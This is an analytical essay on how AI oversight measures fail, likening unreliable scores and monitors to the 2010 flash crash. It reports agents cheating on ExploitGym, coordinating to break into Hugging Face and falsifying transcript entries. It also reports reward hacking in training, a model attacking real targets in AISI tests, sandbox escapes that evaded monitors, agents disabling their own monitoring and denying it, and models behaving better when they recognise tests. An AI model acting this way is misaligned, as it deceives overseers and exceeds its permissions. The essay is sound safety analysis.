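The test score, a routine figure available at the time, would have been little help in detecting the cheating. An agent that submitted a cheated answer would have passed, and one that held back would have failed a task that nobody had ever solved. Neither result would have looked alarming unless someone had checked for passes on the 198 unsolved tasks. If agents had cheated successfully on all of them, the score could have risen by 22 percentage points without any gain in ability. Some agents also volunteered for experiments that risked their own tasks to help the others, which could have lowered the score.

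The score may have been unreliable even before the incident. According to METR, ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to break into through the intended weakness. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, but only 198 had never received a correct answer. If both figures are right, models had already passed roughly 70 to 160 tasks in some unintended way.

OpenAI would have learned more from traffic on the shared service. By 20 July, the part of the service that the agents used as a message board held about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that agents had sent to one another. METR's initial inspection suggested that less than 5 percent of the rest came from ordinary use, so the service was extremely busy but did very little useful work, as in a retry storm.

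Heavy token use was also a warning sign. OpenAI found that the longer agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to explore beyond their permitted environment and join the message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool did detect suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using a message board, but decided that the test did not need to stop. Heavy traffic from agents brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board on 8 July.

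OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Unlike the fund company's program in 2010, OpenAI's staff could tell that something was wrong, but the people running the response did not understand that the agents were working together. Better figures would have helped only if someone with the authority to stop the test had connected them.

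The earlier training of the model behind most of the attack resembles 2010 more closely. OpenAI found that cheating increased during training runs that contributed to the model. For example, one agent that had to recreate a hidden program got access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Training relied automatically on the score, as the selling program relied on volume, so it rewarded successful cheating as if it were good work. It is unclear how much of any improvement in the model's scores came from cheating.

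The agents' own records were not fully reliable either, as METR found false entries about agents' actions in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. All the examples it found were obvious, small-scale tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and warns that they made mistakes.

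### How easily does bad behaviour spread?

Other research suggests that harmful ideas are often easy to contain. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to adopt them and pass them on. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one had instructions to spread a belief. In another, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in the files they kept. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans.

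Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. In the coding project, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 all resisted the idea of AI supremacy, while Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 did not. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions made the agents almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to develop ideas that could overcome the warning. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the researchers found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence that any had been very successful. They conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited".

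Without the warning, agents that had stored instructions for a particular action in their main instruction file passed them on 55 percent of the time in the paired meetings. At that rate, *R* in the branching-process model rises above 1 once each agent meets two others, so the instructions can keep spreading.

Bad behaviour can also be hard to reverse once a group has adopted it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that pressure to conform can lead a group of agents that behave well individually to a harmful consensus, which can persist after the agents that caused it have left. This resembles the metastable failures of overloaded services. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) found that removing a single message often failed to stop harmful behaviour, because other messages had the same effect.

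Anderson accepts that the ideas in *Mind Viruses* were easy to stop, but suggests this may be partly because realistic spread is hard to simulate. The kind of behaviour probably matters too, since a passion for whales distracts an agent from its task, whereas a cheat helps it pass. Vaid's agents had clear instructions from the start not to cheat, but most still copied a cheat that the record showed as accepted.

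Warnings reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments if they came early enough. In the large networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent when those agents stayed silent. In small teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after an honest teammate warned them about an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent cheated after the same warning when the record already labelled the cheat as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted.

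## Code, approvals and bug reports that outgrow checking

Hidden tests can stop some cheating, but most companies also expect people to look at AI output before it takes effect. People read no faster than they did in 2024, but the companies that use AI most now give them far more to read. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported in its stock market prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, adds that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, but notes that Anthropic does not specify what counts as a contribution.

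### Less than half a second per line

As an illustration, suppose that in 2024 a reviewer had ten hours to check 2,000 lines of code:

time per line = 10 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 2,000 = 18 seconds

With 45 times as many lines, the same ten hours allow 0.4 seconds per line. Reviewing all of them at 18 seconds per line would take 450 hours, which is a week of full-time work for more than eleven people. At that pace, one reviewer would get through about 2 percent of the code in ten hours.

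Suppose also that one line in 100 contains a fault, and that careful review catches 90 percent of faults. In 2024, two of the 20 faults got through. Now there are 900 faults in 90,000 lines. The reviewer reads 2,000 lines chosen at random and catches 18 faults, and the other 882 get through. Even if AI reduced the fault rate to a tenth of its old level, about 88 faults would get through. A reviewer who picked the riskiest lines would do better, but would have to know which lines those were.

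Lines of code also vary widely in how much review they need. Renaming a variable throughout a program can change thousands of lines and need only a glance, but a one-line change to a password check may deserve an hour. Much of the new code may never reach a customer. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that went into the company's products. Managers put Claude's share above 90 percent only when they included scripts and experimental code.

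A jump from eight to 45 times in a few months is so large that part of it may come from a broader definition. If the later figure includes throwaway scripts, the load on reviewers has grown by much less than 45 times. Investors who read the prospectus can't tell whether it does, but they may well take the figure as a sign of how productive the company has become. The Decoder considered even the earlier rise unclear evidence of a productivity gain.

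Another Anthropic figure counts pull requests, which are proposed changes that a team can review and merge into its shared code, instead of lines. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who let its coding agent work without asking permission at each step shipped about 25 percent more pull requests. The post gives no defect rate or review time for the extra changes, and teams that adopted this setting may already have differed from the others. It also describes customers whose agents work overnight and leave finished pull requests for engineers to review in the morning. Some of the time these engineers save on approving individual steps therefore goes to reviewing a longer queue of finished work.

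### Eighty agents and an unplayable game

The number of merged changes can reveal little when agents decide what to merge, even though it seems a safer measure than lines of code because someone has to accept each change. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that shows this. Researchers asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. The agents worked for 12 hours, each on its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository.

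In the groups of 80, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and agents using Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980, or about one every 44 seconds. They merged very few, often because the changes conflicted with one another and the agents abandoned them. Agents using newer models merged most of the pull requests they opened. Those using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by avoiding one another's files, while those using Sonnet 5 merged a high share even though they worked on the same files.

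All the games were bad. They ran at a speed that didn't suit people, their interfaces made no sense, and they were very hard to learn. The researchers tried assigning the agents to specialised teams and making one agent chief executive, but neither made much difference.

A manager who compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 by merged changes would have seen a large improvement in teamwork. Teamwork did improve, but the resulting games were still bad. The experiment does not meet the second condition for a true analogue, because the games were bad at every level of merging and did not get worse as merges rose. The merge count therefore did not indicate quality in either direction. The missing check would also have been easy, since a person could have found most of these problems by trying to play.

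### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

People also check agents' actions as they happen. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving."

Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's data. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because if only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9 percent. A more informative figure is that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. However, people can reject a plan because of personal taste, which is less likely with a routine command.

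Agents run many commands without asking anyone to approve them. By June 2026, about 48 percent of active command-line users had set up rules that in effect let the agent run any command without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with every permission prompt turned off.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how well people catch dangerous commands. The testers worked on code in a test environment. They knew the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The researchers also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automatic check that blocks risky actions and allows others.

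| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, and auto mode caught 937, or 89 percent. If both had checked every command, they would have caught 943, only six more than auto mode alone, and the testers would have had to answer every prompt.

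The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17 percent early and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits the second condition, since a log would show more and more completed approvals as the checking behind them weakened. The third condition holds too, because the agent runs a command as soon as the user approves it. But fatigue explains only a small part of the problem, since testers let through about 83 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session, compared with about 95 percent later.

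The testers had little at stake, and developers might be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets its agents work for longer. Its data from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so people who do riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

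The 89 percent figure does not measure how often auto mode stops harmless commands. The post reports that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". Like the block rates of Uber's guardrail, that share does not measure how many blocks were correct.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user has probably answered few prompts that day and may be more alert than the tired testers were. Anthropic also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The results suggest that this review will help only if people treat it as a separate task, as they seem to do with plans, rather than as another prompt to click through.

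### curl's bug reports went from false to exhausting

Open-source projects have less control over their workload, because anyone can send them a report. curl, a widely used data-transfer program, ran a bug bounty that paid people for finding real security flaws. AI made it easy to write a long, convincing report about a flaw that did not exist. In January 2026 seven submissions arrived within 16 hours, and the total for the year had already reached 20, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*.

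Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer, had tried to discourage false reports. According to LWN, he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned some reporters, who could open new accounts. The project ended the bounty that month, which was a remedy for gaming because it removed the money that rewarded people for submitting anything at all.

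Stenberg writes on the blog that carries *curl on OSS-Scanner* that false reports had almost disappeared by spring 2026. Better models may have contributed as much as the end of the payments. But the workload grew as the project received hundreds of reports within a few months, all written with some help from AI, and its main maintainers felt overloaded. Maintainers can quickly close a report once they know it is false, but an accurate one can take more of their time because they have to assess how serious the flaw is, write and test a fix, and publish a warning to users.

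In July the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports. They spent the month reviewing proposed changes that had been waiting and working on neglected parts of the code, which the reports had apparently kept them from doing. When the pause ended, Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had benefited from it but thought it unlikely.

A longer pause could have delayed the next important report, which a researcher at Anthropic submitted on 15 September. It described one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time, which could, in rare circumstances, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours, shortened their release schedule by two weeks and published a fix on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 other vulnerabilities.

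In November the Anthropic service that had found this flaw sent curl 45 more reports in a single email. It rated one medium severity and the other 44 low.

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these recommended a change that would have introduced the weakness it warned about. Only 11 percent of the reports described a vulnerability, but 91 percent (41 of 45) described a real problem of some kind. The confirmation rate was low mostly because the service had overrated ordinary bugs, although a low rate would normally suggest poor reports. The rate also depends on what the maintainers count as a vulnerability, and they had recently raised the threshold for low-severity flaws. When Stenberg wrote about the results, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and the team had not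 yet analysed another 23 ordinary bugs from the same email.

The reports use up the maintainers' capacity, which meets the second condition, but they don't meet the third, because the maintainers can see the queue and don't mistake it for a sign of safety. The maintainers could also stop the flow of reports and change the rules, whereas the selling program in 2010 kept going. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly so that volunteers can help assess them. Stenberg accepts that this will give attackers a little longer to exploit those flaws.

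The count is more likely to mislead whoever sends the reports. In Anthropic's multi-agent experiments, a group of 45 agents found 266 vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, and a separate AI agent decided which findings were valid and new. The post doesn't include the maintainers' own judgments. If they had confirmed the same share as curl did in November, about 30 of the 266 would count as vulnerabilities. This comparison is rough because the two sets of findings came from different systems, but it shows how much a total can depend on who checks the findings.

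### Proofs that nobody has to read

Checking can be automated. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, and another program, the proof checker, checks every step. Formal verification used to be far too slow for most software. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Verifying CompCert, which translates code into a form computers can run, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines.

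AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that others had missed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that all the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software.

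These libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The project automatically converted the tests into formal statements, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude then proved that each test program would run without such failures on any input of up to 64 megabytes, whereas a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

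The proofs averaged about 600,000 lines per test program, which suggests about 300 programs in total. A person who wants to know what Claude proved can read 300 short tests instead of 180 million lines of proof. The proof checker verifies the proofs themselves, and its accuracy doesn't fall as the volume grows. This is a strong reply to the worry about review capacity, because the output can grow without a matching rise in human work.

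The number of lines is still a poor measure of how much anyone has proved. The 180 million lines are 900 times as many as in the seL4 proof, but they mainly rule out memory errors, and a library with no memory errors can still return a wrong answer. The total is also uncertain, because Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the number of lines Claude wrote for the project at a billion, which may include discarded attempts.

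Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that AI has moved the bottleneck from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. They work for Runtime Verification, which specialises in such decisions, but their argument is sound. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to describe some of the company's software in a formal language and got 16 pull requests that fixed real bugs. They welcome this as a way to find bugs. But when a model describes the program, chooses the property and writes the proof, it may prove something about its own description that does not hold for the actual code. The library project had some protection against this, because its statements came from existing tests and its proofs were about the compiled code that a computer runs.

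A proof that a program is correct also doesn't cover the software the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fuzz test of a compression program that had a proof of correctness in Lean, a language for writing proofs. The test found a buffer overflow, a common and often dangerous memory error. The error was in Lean's runtime, which the program needs in order to run, and not in the verified program.

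Tests can also help check a large rewrite, such as a translation of an old program into a safer programming language. The old program shows what the new one should do with any input, so a team can check far more code this way than it could read. The method works less well for anything the tests leave out. Stenberg rules out rewriting curl in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. He expects a rewrite to bring new problems for some time, and points out that curl runs on many more platforms than Rust does. The current maintainers are not Rust experts, so they would struggle to review even a version that passed every test.

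### When one model checks another

Most software has no complete formal description, so companies also use AI models to review the work of other models. The benefit depends on whether the reviewers miss different faults. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80 percent of faults and examine 1,000 faulty changes. The first misses 200.

| Chance that the second reviewer also misses one of these | Faults that get past both |
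|---|---|
| 20% (independent reviewers) | 40 |
| 60% | 120 |
| 100% (identical blind spots) | 200 |

In every row, the records would show that two reviewers had checked each change. In the last row, the second review adds an approval without adding any protection, much as circular trading adds volume without anyone absorbing the position.

Copies of the same model seem to share many habits. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. In tests that did not involve code review, Anthropic also examined whether groups of four agents could choose the better of two options, for example in hiring or investment, when each agent held only some of the facts. For most models, the majority chose correctly in only 17 to 36 percent of cases, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.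 The agents tended to settle on the option that the shared evidence favored and gave too little weight to facts that only one of them knew. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, so newer models may avoid much of this problem.

AI review can still catch many problems. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments rejected nearly every cheat. At Anthropic, auto mode blocked Claude's attempt to publish an internal report on a public website after an upload failed. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, tested auto mode by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding work. Auto mode missed 12 percent of these actions before Anthropic improved the check and 7 percent afterward.

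However, researchers planted the dangerous commands in the tester study, and Apollo supplied the attacks in its own test. Neither result shows how well auto mode catches mistakes Claude makes on its own that a similar model might also overlook. A better test would use real faults from Claude's work and compare reviewers built on the same model with reviewers built on other models.

Agents that react alike can also overwhelm a service they share. When Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, the agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests but only 117 accepted jobs. An automated review service could be overloaded in the same way if many agents kept resubmitting work until it passed.

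## Safety tests that models recognise as tests

A safety score can become less reliable even when people don't have too much work to check. Before releasing a model, developers test it by giving it chances to misbehave, such as leaving a password where an agent could find it. If the model recognises the tests and behaves better in them, its score can improve while the safety margin shrinks, because the tests become a poorer guide to how it behaves in use.

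### How researchers detect evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes it from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. A model that always recognises tests but never changes its behaviour would still get accurate scores. In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic asks for this consistency. Claude may mention that it suspects a test, but should act as if the consequences could be real.

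The simplest way to detect awareness is to check whether the reasoning a model writes before answering mentions being tested. Some real conversations prompt such remarks too, for example when users try out a model's abilities or ask for help with school assignments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore compares how often the remarks appear in safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. But the report cautions that a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

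Models can also say more often that they suspect a test for minor reasons. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30 percent more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them.

Researchers can also ask a model whether a conversation comes from a test. Frontier models answer better than chance, although the best one in a study cited by *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) did worse than a simple human baseline. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a correct answer doesn't show whether the model noticed the test while doing the original task.

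Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, can detect suspicion of being tested that doesn't appear in the model's output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied them to six models. The best probe for each model would rank a test prompt as more test-like than a real prompt more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken the signal the probe found, a method called steering, to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

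These methods often disagree. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found at least three weakly related kinds of awareness in open models, and only one of 15 correlations between its measures was statistically significant. The percentage of tests in which a model is "aware" therefore means little without the method used to measure it.

### Results for Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

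Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. One test of the model used a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5 and 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an outside review of the results.

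Claude Sonnet 5 had shown the same combination in June. Anthropic reported that the model did better than its predecessor on most alignment measures and voiced suspicion that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning.

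The main figures for Mythos 5.2 come from four different tests:

| Test | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weakened sandbox | Scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside | 3.1% |
| Anthropic's behaviour audit | Transcripts in which internal signs of test awareness were connected to a choice the model made | 43% |
| AISI's alignment evaluation | Cases in which the model considered that it might be in one | 96% |
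| AISI's weakest simulated sandbox | Escapes without an alert, as a share of the attempts the model carried out | 45% |

The two awareness figures use different criteria. A model that briefly mentions it might be in a test could count towards the 96 percent. The 43 percent required an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity to connect its awareness to a concrete choice. According to cheema, earlier Claude models scored between 32 and 36 percent on this stricter measure.

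The two sandbox figures are also compatible, because Anthropic measured how often the model strayed outside the sandbox, while AISI measured how well it could escape when told to. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, the model refused in 64 percent of runs even with its safeguards switched off. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs (45 percent of the remaining 36 percent).

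OpenAI's November results for GPT-6.2 Astra are also mixed. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. According to OpenAI's system card, the model also showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

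### Better behaviour or a less informative test?

A result like Anthropic's may mean that training made the model less willing to break out of a sandbox, or that the model recognised the test and held back. Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed over these explanations for newer models' better behaviour, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

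A measured failure rate combines two kinds of run:

measured rate = share suspicious × rate when suspicious + share unsuspicious × rate when unsuspicious

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs when it suspects a test and in 20 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects 30 percent of its tests, the measured rate is 14.3 percent. If a later version suspects 90 percent of them, the measured rate falls to 2.9 percent, even though the model is no safer with real users.

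The same formula limits how much awareness can explain. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never left the sandbox when it was suspicious and otherwise behaved at least as badly as Mythos 5. To score 3.1 percent, it would have had to be suspicious in at least 92 percent of the scenarios (1 − 3.1 ÷ 39). AISI's 96 percent shows that suspicion can be that common, but not how common it was in Anthropic's sandbox. Opus 5.5 did almost as well there while voicing less suspicion, which is modest evidence that Anthropic's training really has improved. Some improvement seems likely, but we can't tell how much from these results.

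Comparing runs of the same test in which a model does and doesn't suspect it is being tested gives more direct evidence. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, made this comparison on hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of episodes when it suspected a test and in 39 percent when it didn't, and two other open-weight models showed a gap in the same direction. But the episodes weren't identical, and an obviously staged danger could both make a model suspicious and make the right response easier to see, so suspicion may not have caused the whole gap.

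Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In one *SayDo* episode, the model considered that refusing might be correct, decided that the test probably called for pouring a liquid, and poured it.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when AISI tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5 with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI later recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

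If a model is careless because it thinks nothing is real, a test could in principle overstate the danger. But Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. This is sensible, since Mythos 5 has mistaken real people for simulated ones. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model recognises the test, because it may have behaved well only for that reason.

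Researchers could help separate the two explanations by using steering to weaken the model's internal representation of being tested, then rerunning the sandbox scenarios. A rate that stayed near 3 percent would suggest a real improvement, while a rise towards 39 percent would suggest that the good score depended on the model recognising the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier work in which steering changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

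Finding no change would be hard to interpret, however, because the steering might have failed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, steering had much less effect on a larger model family than on a smaller one.

cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The criticism is fair, because a reader needs that estimate to know how far to trust the score. Anthropic does recognise the general problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes among its limitations.

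Developers can also make tests harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used three measures to compare how often GPT-5.2 showed awareness of being tested in simulated deployments, which imitate real use, and in production. On all three, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate, much closer than in traditional tests. When the model voiced suspicion, it was also less likely to affect the model's decisions than in traditional alignment tests. A factor of 2.6 still leaves room for error, and GPT-5.2 is much older than GPT-6.2 Astra.

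### A thousand clean runs, or forty

The following hypothetical shows how much evidence suspicion can remove. Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 percent, and it is close to:

upper bound = 3 ÷ number of clean runs

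For 1,000 runs, the bound is about 0.3 percent. If the model voiced suspicion in 960 of them, the other 40 runs alone give a bound of about 7.5 percent, 25 times as high (the exact value is 7.2 percent).

The developer can use all 1,000 runs only if it has evidence that suspicion doesn't change the model's behaviour. Without that evidence, the 960 runs in which the model suspected a test are of little help in estimating the risk in real use, where suspicion is presumably less common. To restore the bound of 0.3 percent, the developer would need 1,000 clean runs without suspicion, which would take about 25,000 runs in total if only 4 percent were free of suspicion.

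The 7.5 percent figure is an upper bound, and the model's true failure rate could be zero. But the bound may be too low, because the model could have recognised some of the 40 tests without saying so. Those 40 scenarios may also have been the mildest, with little to arouse suspicion or tempt the model to misbehave.

### When a monitor raises no alerts

Developers also monitor models after testing, often by having another model review an agent's actions and reasoning. A month without alerts is reassuring if the monitor works well, but developers can't tell from an empty log whether it does. Suppose an agent misbehaves ten times in a month. A monitor that catches 90 percent of misbehaviour will almost certainly raise at least one alert, but one that catches only 5 percent has a 60 percent chance of raising none (0.95¹⁰).

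In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which an agent had weakened its own monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, the agents took routine instructions as permission to do so, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this could be a "benign" form of excessive persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the motive, weakening a monitor makes both alerts less likely and misbehaviour more dangerous.

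Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (METR), argues that developers should treat the systems that record agents' behaviour as security-critical, because monitoring is of little use if an agent can subvert it. Rein notes that current models still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. In one OpenAI case, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, although the run continued for another two and a half hours.

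Some of that evidence is becoming harder to obtain. AISI uses "monitorability" to mean the extent to which monitors can catch a system's misbehaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

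One such property is a model's need to write down its reasoning. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without doing so that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit among models AISI had tested was about six minutes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind says its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models but that its written reasoning is still legible and informative.

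Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

A monitor that sees only actions cannot fully make up for the loss. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, earlier models escaped unnoticed in fewer than 15 percent of the attempts they carried out, and Mythos 5.2 in 45 percent. A still newer model, which AISI identifies only by the codename DERWENT, did so in 32 percent. The monitor still caught almost every escape that needed the most complex steps, and AISI considers monitoring useful.

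Alerts can also be missing because nobody searched the right records. After learning that Claude models might have reached the internet during hacking tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found all four known cases and no others as serious.

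The second search is much better evidence of absence than the first, but finding four known cases is a weak check on its accuracy. A search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). The first filter removed the other 98 percent of transcripts before the second stage, so the conclusion depends heavily on that filter.

### Closer to faked depth than to a surge in volume

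Evaluation awareness meets only some of the conditions for a true analogue of the flash crash. The first plausibly holds, because a model that behaves well in tests will often behave well elsewhere. The third clearly holds, because developers rely on safety results when deciding whether to release a model.

The second condition doesn't hold in its original form, because no burst of activity uses up the margin. Growing capabilities may still have a similar effect, though, by making models better at both following rules and recognising tests. Scores would then rise while becoming less informative. The published results fit this account, but they don't separate better behaviour from better test recognition well enough to establish it.

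Navinder Sarao's spoofing is a closer comparison. His fake depth was not there for real buyers, and good behaviour that depends on a model recognising a test could likewise be missing in real use. In both cases, the party being measured affects the measure. The circular trading that raised volume in 2010, by contrast, was not a response to anyone measuring it.

Sarao intended to deceive other traders, but a model need not intend to deceive anyone. Training might teach it to behave cautiously in situations that look like tests, much as reward hacking can arise when training rewards a flawed score.

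A silent monitor is more like the bid-ask spread that afternoon, which stayed tight while depth disappeared.

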